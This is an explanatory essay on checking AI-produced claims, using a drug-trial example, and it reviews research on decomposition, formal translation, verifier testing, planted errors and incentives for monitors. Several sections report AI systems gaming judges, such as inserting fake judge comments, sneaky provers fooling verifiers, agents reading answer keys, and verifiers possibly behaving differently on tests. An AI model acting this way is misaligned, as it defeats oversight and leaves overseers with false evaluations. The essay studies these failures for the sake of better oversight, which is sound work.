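Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that when an oracle signs its answers, a single prover can convince a verifier of the result of any computation that uses them, with far less work for the verifier than the computation takes. The proof assumes only the kind of hash function that the spot-check protocol uses, and it doesn't require an honest opponent or a robust computation. A prover could therefore show that an even number of 10,000 expert judgments came out "yes". The verifier would save work, but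 the expert would still have to make and sign all 10,000 judgments.

The proof can also keep the data secret. The manufacturer of Drug D could show that the totals of 30 and 60 follow from 1,200 signed files without letting the regulator read any of them. Chiesa and colleagues also prove that no protocol can offer this secrecy for every computation if the answers carry no signatures, even with a second debater. One of their examples is a company that wants to show that a new molecule has certain properties without revealing its structure, but a verifier has to identify the molecule to ask a laboratory about it.

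Chiesa and colleagues state that the signer must still be trusted to sign only genuine answers and keep the key private. Signatures on separate files also don't show that the set is complete. If the manufacturer treated 640 patients and showed the 600 most favourable files, every signature would be valid. The hospital would also have to sign the list of everyone who enrolled, and somebody would have to know that the list matters.

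### Choosing the parts

The tools check only the parts they receive. A model could split the Drug D claim into the number of patients, the two stroke counts and the date of registration, and every part would pass. If the model omitted the patients who dropped out, the tools would not detect the omission.

Automated fact-checking systems often split texts into short statements called atomic claims, which can remove the context a statement needs. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) gathered statements from 14 public fact-checking tests and used a language model to remove those that could not be checked without more context, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." The model removed about 42% of the statements. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a trade-off in which the smallest parts are hard to interpret alone, while parts with enough context may contain several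 facts.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, measured how splitting claims into parts affects verification. They split complex claims posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 parts. Annotators marked each part as true, false or unverified and highlighted the evidence for it. The language model Qwen3-14B then judged the whole claims.

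| What the model received | Score (macro-F1) |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with people's verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Parts with people's verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Parts with their own evidence but no verdicts | 0.549 |
| Parts with their own evidence and verdicts from a model | 0.596 |
| Parts with a model's verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

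Splitting a claim into parts clearly helped when people had already matched the evidence to the parts and judged each one. When a model judged the parts and nobody had sorted the evidence, the score was far lower than for the unsplit claim. On a larger collection of fact-checks, giving the model unjudged parts lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688. Much of the benefit in the third row therefore came from the annotators' knowledge.

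Training a model to split claims into parts helps somewhat. With the best such model in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a verifier reached 71.4% accuracy across six tests on which guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was lower with a verifier the model had not trained with, so a good way to split a claim depends partly on which verifier will check the parts.

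### Translating claims into formal statements

A proof checker can only check the part of a claim that somebody has written in its formal language, and that translation can be wrong, as the Drug D example shows. Lean treats 30 and 600 as natural numbers by default, and its division of natural numbers drops the remainder, so 30/600 and 60/600 are both 0. The kernel would correctly accept a proof that the risk with the drug is half the risk without it, because 0 is half of 0. It would also accept a proof that the two risks are equal. A person who knows the convention would write the numbers as fractions, but the kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the doctor meant.

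Similar mistakes are common even in the problem collections used to test AI provers. According to *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), about 40% of the formal statements in one widely used collection contained an error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five collections and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, many of them duplicates or false alarms. In 398 cases, they also produced a machine-checked proof that the statement was defective. In one problem, the assumptions contradicted each other, so a prover could derive any conclusion. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) lists other causes of error, including missing brackets, omitted assumptions and typos that spread from one publication to the next.

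Newer models appear to translate better. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses a mechanical test on problems with a single right answer. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the formal statement cannot mean what the problem means. The test flagged 1.8% of the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had translated. The true error rate may be higher, because a wrong translation that allows only one answer passes the test. The test also caught errors that AI judges missed. In a wider set of runs, two judges reviewed 225 flagged statements, and both called 17 of them faithful until they learned that Lean had accepted proofs of two answers.

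A translator can also repair the mistake that the checker should have found. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns students' handwritten proofs into Lean and reports which steps fail. If the translator silently corrected a flawed step, the student would never learn about the flaw, so the tool translates each formal step back into ordinary language for the student to compare with the original. Language models translate in both directions, so the comparison can go wrong too. In supervision, if a translator turned a false claim into a similar true one, the kernel would accept something nobody had claimed.

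### Choosing sources

A lookup can return a false record. For *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) sampled 700 facts from English Wikipedia and used an AI system to search for contradictions elsewhere in the encyclopedia. People confirmed contradictions for 23 of the facts, or 3.3%, which is a minimum because the system may have missed some. For example, one table dated the first Duke of Châtellerault's title to 1492, the year he was born, while the articles date it to 1515.

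Such errors carry over into the tests researchers use for fact-checking. In FEVEROUS, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, 7.3% of the claims labelled "supported" are contradicted elsewhere in Wikipedia. A verifier that stops at the first supporting passage would accept them. Finding these contradictions is hard to automate. The best detector had a 75% chance of ranking a random contradicted fact above a random consistent one, where guessing gives 50%. Even a perfect contradiction detector would miss errors that every article repeats.

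A verifier can also pick the wrong records from a reliable source. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 63 real claims with three kinds of evidence:

- With the evidence supplied by the dataset's annotators, it was right on 87.3%.
- With no evidence, it was right on 81.0%.
- With passages from a simple keyword search, it was right on 38.1%.

Bad evidence was much worse than none, just as wrong reference answers were for judges. The sample is small, though, a better search would presumably do less harm, and the drop on 55 climate claims was only 9 points. Memory probably contributed to the 81% score without evidence, since professional fact-checkers had already published verdicts on these claims. A new claim like the one about Drug D would have no published verdicts to remember.

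### From parts to a verdict

*ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a typical fact-checking system, which writes questions about the claim, searches the web, extracts answers and has a model combine them into a verdict. The paper's own system gave the right verdict on 62.6% of 500 real claims, compared with 75.2% for the best system it cites. With the rest of the system unchanged, a small model giving the final verdict scored 28.0% and GPT-4o scored 39.6%. The small model reached 62.6% after training on claims that people had already labelled, so much of its skill in weighing the evidence came from people's earlier verdicts.

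A fixed rule, such as accepting a claim only if every part passes, needs no such training and is easier to trust. But it rejects more true claims as the number of parts grows, as happens with repeated checks by a fallible person. *DecMetrics* (2025) found that this rule slightly lowered performance, and suggests that true claims fail because of unimportant parts that are hard to verify.

The rule also accepts texts whose statements are all true but together imply something false. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, reordered the events in summaries of books and television episodes so that each statement stayed true but the story suggested the wrong causes. In one example, a man was violent before a breakup, but the reordered summary makes his violence look like a reaction to the woman's later outing with someone else. When GPT-4o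 mini judged whole texts against the source, it had a 64% chance of scoring an accurate summary above a misleading one. When it checked each atomic fact separately, as a standard method does, the chance was 50%, no better than guessing. Zheng and colleagues' own method, which also checks the order of events, does better.

The Drug D claim can mislead in the same way. Every part may be correct even if the drug does nothing, because doctors may have given the drug to their healthier patients. Whoever combines the parts has to know what else could explain the result.

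### The verdict "unresolved"

Narrow tools are most useful in a system that is allowed to leave a claim undecided. In the model of the gaps, the verifier guessed on the 40% of claims for which it lacked the decisive fact. It could instead return "unresolved" for those claims.

| Outcome | Verifier guesses | Verifier returns "unresolved" |
|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted, spread at random | 28% | 0% |
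| False claims accepted, prover targets the gaps | 70% | 0% |
| True claims accepted | 88% | 60% |
| Claims left for an expert | 0% | 40%, or more if the prover targets the gaps |

A dishonest prover can then waste an expert's time, but it can't get a false claim accepted. This result depends on the verifier identifying which facts it lacks. That is easy for a registry lookup, because the record is either there or missing. Language models are much worse at it. According to *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), no system in a recent competition scored above 0.1 out of 1 on claims whose correct label was "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence".

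A program can enforce some caution in a language model's verdicts. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a language model gives a verdict along with the passages it relied on, and fixed rules then test whether the reply justifies the verdict. "Supported" stands only if the model reports that the evidence covers the whole claim. If the model finds passages on both sides, the verdict has to be "conflicting evidence". When a claim reports what somebody said, a second model call checks that the passages establish the speaker, the statement and the time. The program changes any verdict that breaks a rule to "not enough information". The rules are simple enough to trust, but they rely on the model's account of the evidence, so a "supported" verdict still passes if the model wrongly reports full coverage.

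Akhter and colleagues conclude that abstaining on part of a claim spreads fewer errors to the whole than judging that part wrongly. Their evidence is thin. They compared Qwen3-14B, which left 16% of parts unverified, with a more cautious classifier, which left 35% unverified. When each part had its own evidence, the final scores were 0.596 with Qwen's verdicts and 0.584 with the classifier's, and that difference is well within the variation between runs. The classifier was clearly worse at judging the parts, so abstaining more often may have partly made up for its weaker judgment, but it also caught only 4% of the false parts.

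People may not treat an "unresolved" verdict as neutral. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* cites an experiment in which an unsure answer from a language model influenced how readers judged headlines. The verdict is safest when the claim then goes to someone who can investigate it, and that person needs the knowledge that the tools lacked.

### An explicit model of the world

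*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes writing that knowledge down where people can inspect it. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right. The world model needn't describe everything, but where possible it should allow for more than will actually happen, so that the guarantee covers every case that might matter.

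The same idea works for a claim. A model of the Drug D trial could consist of three assumptions:

1. A random draw decided who took the drug.
2. The files record every stroke correctly, except among patients who left the trial.
3. At most ten of the treated patients left.

In the worst case, all ten had an unrecorded stroke and no untreated patient did. The risk with the drug would then be 40/600, or 6.7%, compared with 10% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the relative reduction in risk would run from about 2% to 55%. The data would still suggest, but barely, that the drug prevents strokes, and they would no longer support the claim that it halves the risk. A program can do this calculation, and a doctor can dispute the three assumptions without reading 1,200 files. Regulators could use the same kind of model for many other trials, so the work of examining it would be useful each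 time.

Somebody must now verify the world model. "At most ten treated patients left" is a claim about the world, and so is "a random draw decided who took the drug". The model also leaves out whatever its author didn't think of, such as whether the scans can detect small strokes. Adding detail closes some of these gaps, but a model that covered everything relevant might be as hard to inspect as the AI system it was meant to check. The proposal still has some use, because three written assumptions are easier to challenge than the unstated ones behind a language model's verdict. Tools can also help check some of them, as when a signed enrolment list shows how many patients left.

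A world model is harder to inspect if a machine learns it from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes AI agents that learn a predictive model while building a simpler symbolic version that software can analyse formally. It cites earlier work that measured the error this simplification introduces. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and argues that errors in observation, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions even when a model predicts well, and that these errors can persist through later updates.

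The proposal's main test so far is Safeguarded AI, a programme with a similar design run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and it has changed course. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped choosing a dedicated team to develop the necessary AI capabilities because it expected ordinary progress in frontier models to supply many of them soon. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* emphasises open-source tools that let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified work quickly and at large scale.

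If ARIA is right about AI progress, AI agents will soon write world models as well as proofs. A kernel can check the proofs, but the world models will also come from an untrusted prover, so someone will still have to check facts such as how many patients left the Drug D trial.

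## Testing a verifier on known answers

The verifier that checks how many patients left the Drug D trial will often be a model or an expert whose reasoning nobody can audit. The hospital can still find out how often the verifier is wrong by giving it claims whose truth the hospital already knows, hiding the answers and counting the mistakes. This doesn't require a stronger verifier, and it requires expert knowledge only for the test claims.

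### What 300 tests show

The arithmetic is the same as for random spot checks on a prover. A verifier that rejects 300 random false claims in a row accepts fewer than about 1% of all false claims, with 95% confidence. For any number of tests $n$ above about 30, the upper limit is close to

$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember this rule when someone reports a series of operations with no complications. Fifty such operations rule out only complication rates above about 6%.

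If each test claim takes an expert an hour to prepare, as the questions in *No Free Labels* did, one expert would need about eight weeks to prepare 300. The test result then applies to any number of similar claims.

Several details weaken the result in practice:

- Only false claims test for false acceptance. If 60 of the 300 test claims are false, a perfect score gives a limit of about 5%.
- One mistake in 300 false claims raises the limit to 1.6%, and ten raise it to 5.6%.
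- Errors in the answer key count against the verifier. If 2% of the answers are wrong, a perfect verifier will appear to make about six mistakes in 300, for a limit of 3.9%.
- Very low error rates need very long tests. To show that a verifier accepts fewer than one false claim in 10,000, the hospital needs about 30,000 false claims.

A doctor mainly wants to know what fraction of the accepted claims are false, and that also depends on how often the prover sends false claims. Suppose the verifier accepts every true claim and 1% of false ones. If half of the incoming claims are false, about one accepted claim in a hundred will be false. If a careless prover sends 99 false claims for every true one, about half of the accepted claims will be false.

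The limit also holds only for claims from the same population as the tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers adjusted its instructions until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a 15-directory subset. On the full suite of 54 code repositories, agreement with the same instructions was 51.9%. The 80% partly measured how well the developers had fitted the instructions to the subset. A hospital that changes its verifier after seeing its mistakes on a test needs new claims for the next test.

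### Claims that nobody has settled

The hospital can test the verifier only on claims that people can check, but it wants to use the verifier on claims they can't. It could test the verifier on 300 old drug claims that large trials have since confirmed or refuted. Those claims are probably better documented than the one about Drug D, and a language model may have read the trial results during training. A perfect score would then partly reflect the model's memory of those results.

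A verifier's error rate also depends on the prover. In the solar-cell experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 without the computed answers was worse at catching the best system's mistakes than any other system's. A verifier's good record against last year's prover may therefore be little evidence of how well it will check this year's.

Suppose 90% of the hospital's claims resemble the tests. A clean record on 300 tests limits false acceptance to 1% for those claims but sets no limit for the other 10%. In the worst case, the verifier accepts about 11% of all false claims.

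One remedy is to test the verifier on claims whose truth will only become known later. In Goldman's example, a novice can check an expert's prediction of an eclipse by waiting to see whether it happens. Similarly, the verifier might judge 300 claims about trials that are still running. Somebody records its verdicts, and the hospital marks them when the trial results come out. The verifier can't have memorised the answers, and nobody can pick claims it is already known to get right.

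But if the trials take three years, the hospital learns about a verifier that its supplier has probably replaced by then. A trial's results are also claims about the world, so somebody has to trust that the trial was sound.

### Weak spots that random tests miss

A clean test record shows only average performance, but Zhang and colleagues require a bound that holds against every prover strategy. Suppose the verifier accepts any claim that cites a particular respected journal, and one in a thousand false claims cites it. A test on 300 random false claims will miss this flaw 74% of the time. A prover that discovers the flaw can cite the journal every time, and the verifier will accept all of its false claims.

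Training that rewards a prover for accepted claims acts as a search for such flaws. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied which flaws this search finds. The starting model gave 174,760 answers, and only 19 of them matched any of 14 known families of tricks. A random sample of 300 of these answers would have had about a 3% chance of containing one.

A trick can spread only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge rewards it. Before training, the researchers measured how often the model produced each trick and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. They combined the two rates into a measure called "exposure", which predicted which tricks the model would exploit. The scores below give the chance that a measure ranks a random exploited trick above a random unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

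| Measure taken before training | Score |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| How often the judge wrongly accepts the trick | 0.937 |
| How often the model produces the trick | 0.847 |
| The judge's ordinary accuracy | 0.379 |

The judge's accuracy, the figure developers usually report, was misleading for this purpose. The researchers varied how often the model produced each trick at the start, so exposure may be a less reliable guide in ordinary training. Exposure also covers only tricks that somebody has thought to list.

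The search can exploit a verifier's flaws without changing the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that gave high marks to explanations containing certain keywords. An automatic optimiser rewrote the instructions of the system under test so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of those words. The scores rose, although the boilerplate added nothing to the explanations.

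### Training against a judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) followed this process in detail in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, using a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, and the model being trained soon overtook it. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results.

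With the judge alone, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or an opponent. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. The model also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge had not changed.

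In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution. If the solution won six of eight votes, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% | Held for many training steps |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

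Debate recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of correct answers. The gain at the peak was only two points, and the figure for correct answers comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the gain, because developers without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

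The limits weren't enough for a much weaker judge, which had to answer in under fifty words and without reasoning first. The critic invented quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply to the critic brought accuracy close to what the standard judge had reached with one critique.

Mathematics probably flatters debate, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive errors to be harder to detect on questions without such a firm check.

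They also found that tricks for persuading a judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. They attribute this to the judge having much the same weaknesses on every question. This helps when testing with known answers, because a trick that appears in nearly every solution will also appear in a small set of labelled problems. With 300 labelled problems, developers could measure accuracy to within about five percentage points at each stage of training and stop when it collapsed. They would miss a small decline, or a trick that works only on questions nobody can mark.

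A second judge that takes no part in training can also help detect when a model is exploiting the training judge, but not dependably, because the same tricks may fool both. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), tricks that models learned against two of the judges also partly fooled a judge from another family, while tricks learned against a third judge hardly did. Within one family of judges, models learned to exploit the weaker ones faster.

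### Verifiers that learn from attacks

Developers can also search for the weak spots themselves and train the verifier on what they find. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school maths problems. Each round had two stages:

1. A small verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions by the provers from earlier rounds.
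2. A larger prover trained against this verifier in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned them for wrong solutions that did.

The next verifier was trained from scratch, with the new sneaky solutions added to its training data. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues then attacked the verifiers with separately trained sneaky provers. After the first round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training compute withstood all three types of attack for 8,000 steps. A verifier with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of them until the last round. They note that the attacks are far from complete and that nobody has a simple way to test a verifier against every possible sneaky prover.

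Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because a similar model can easily predict the verifier's mistakes.

The provers' solutions also became easier for people to check. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only for correct answers, contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging its work. After training against verifiers, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct.

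The method needs a known answer to every training problem, because those answers determine which solutions the verifier learns to reject and how both roles are rewarded. A wrong answer in the key would train the verifier to accept a false claim. Kirchner and colleagues expect the method to be less useful where answers are too hard or expensive to collect, unless the skill carries over from other subjects, which they did not test.

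Training a model to make its solutions easy to check also lowers its accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues call this the legibility tax, and a later estimate put it at about 20 percentage points, with 60% of answers correct instead of 80%. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided it by using separate models for solving and explaining. They trained the solver only to get answers right. A translator then rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the answer. A sneaky version of the translator receives the correct answer and argues for a different one.

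| Model | Correct answers on school maths |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model that solves and explains | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The models were small and old, and Kim and Lee suggest the single model may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. When the solver is wrong, the translator is supposed to argue for the wrong answer, so safety depends on the verifier, which again learned from labelled answers.

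### Where to send the experts

Expert labels are scarce, so it matters which claims the expert sees. The obvious rule is to send the claims on which the judge reports the least confidence. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tested this rule with a recent judge, gpt-5.6-terra, and 500 simulated three-sided dice. The judge read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would fall. Lail knew the true odds, which made it possible to measure the judge's error exactly, on a scale from 0 to 2.

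| What the description revealed | Average error | Judge's stated confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| A weak hint | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Which way the die leaned | 0.34 | 59.1 |
| Almost everything | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The judge reported its highest confidence when it had no relevant knowledge. Across individual dice, its errors were slightly larger when its confidence was higher, and sending its low-confidence cases to an expert worked no better than sending cases chosen at random.

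Lail's method separates the judge's ignorance from disagreement among experts. A few stroke specialists' opinions help a great deal if the judge doesn't know what specialists think, but another opinion won't settle the matter if specialists are split over whether a 24% reduction in risk justifies a drug's side effects.

The method counts the judge's prediction as some number of expert labels and estimates that number from labels already collected. Suppose the prediction counts as five labels, the judge predicts that 80% of experts will accept a claim, and one of the five experts who labeled it accepted it. The combined estimate is $(5\times0.8+1)/10=50\%$. The more labels a claim already has, the less the next one is likely to change the estimate.

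Lail tried this on 3,113 pairs of sentences that 100 people had each labelled. When a tenth of the pairs went to annotators, choosing them by the judge's ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing them by its total uncertainty. But a simpler rule, which sends the pairs with the fewest labels so far, did about as well as choosing by ignorance (14.3 units of error removed, against 15.0). The judge was about equally ignorant about every pair, so only the label counts distinguished them. Lail adds that the method has no defence against a deceptive judge that manipulates the signals used to decide how much to trust it.

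An expert who sees only the hardest claims can't tell how often the verifier is wrong overall, so the hospital still needs a separate random sample for the 300-test limit.

### Planted errors

The hospital can also make its own test claims. It copies 50 patient files, changes a diagnosis in each and mixes them with the files that the verifier will check. The hospital already knows these copies are wrong because it changed them. If the verifier catches 45 of the 50, it probably catches about 90% of real errors too. If it has also flagged 18 real errors, it has probably missed about two.

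Testing a verifier with planted errors works only if they are as hard to find as real ones and the verifier can't tell they were planted. The hospital also plants only the kinds of error it has thought of. A changed diagnosis doesn't test whether the verifier would notice that doctors gave the drug to healthier patients. The answers must stay secret. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes early runs in which AI agents could open files left over from earlier evaluations and read the answer key.

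Economists have studied planted errors as a way to motivate human monitors. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (working paper 2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012), David Rahman imagines a restaurant owner, Ann, who pays Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. A bonus for reporting a mismatch would tempt Bob to invent one, and a flat wage would give him no reason to check.

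In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Suppose she takes money one night in ten and pays $90 for a correct report on those nights and $10 on the others. If Bob always gives the same report without counting, he earns $9 a night on average, whichever report it is. If he counts, he earns $18. Airport security similarly superimposes images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens.

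Rahman discusses two weaknesses of the scheme, the first being that rare tests need large payments. If Ann took money one night in a hundred, she would have to pay $900 for a correct report to give Bob the same incentive. The scheme also fails if somebody tells Bob which nights are tests. Taken literally, it would also make Bob lose his pay on a night when a real thief has emptied the till. A hospital should therefore score its verifier only on files for which it already knows the correct answer.

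### Incentives for a model

Rahman's contract works because Bob can count the money but might not bother without an incentive. A fixed model receives no wage, so planted errors can only measure its accuracy. Rewards during training can serve the same purpose as a wage. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded their critic for verdicts that matched the true answers, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Training it to convince the judge of the truth worked only slowly. But a reward can't supply missing facts, just as no wage would let Bob count the money if Ann kept the till locked.

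Bob counts every night because any night may be a test. But a verifier model that can recognise tests might behave differently on planted files without anyone noticing, and then its record would mean little.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, his Nobel lecture, considers how societies escape an endless chain of guards. His answers carry over to models unevenly:

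- Some guards are honest by disposition. A model might be too, but somebody would have to establish this, which is the original problem.
- Three guards can watch one another in a circle. Three models can do the same, but they may share the same blind spots.
- A physical device can enforce a rule without a guard, like the spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. A proof checker is similar.
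- Voters can dismiss officials who tolerate corruption, and ambitious officials may expose it to advance their careers. A model has no office or career to lose, but the company that supplies it does.

The incentives therefore apply best to the people who build and run the verifier. A hospital could pay its supplier according to how many planted errors the verifier catches, as long as the supplier can't find out which files contain them. If another firm plants the errors, somebody has to watch that firm too. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) shows that no one guards the guardians in such a chain if they have no ethical motives, rewards and punishments are limited, and neighbours in the chain can make corrupt deals. A hospital that plants the errors itself has a shorter chain, and its own patients suffer if a false claim gets through.
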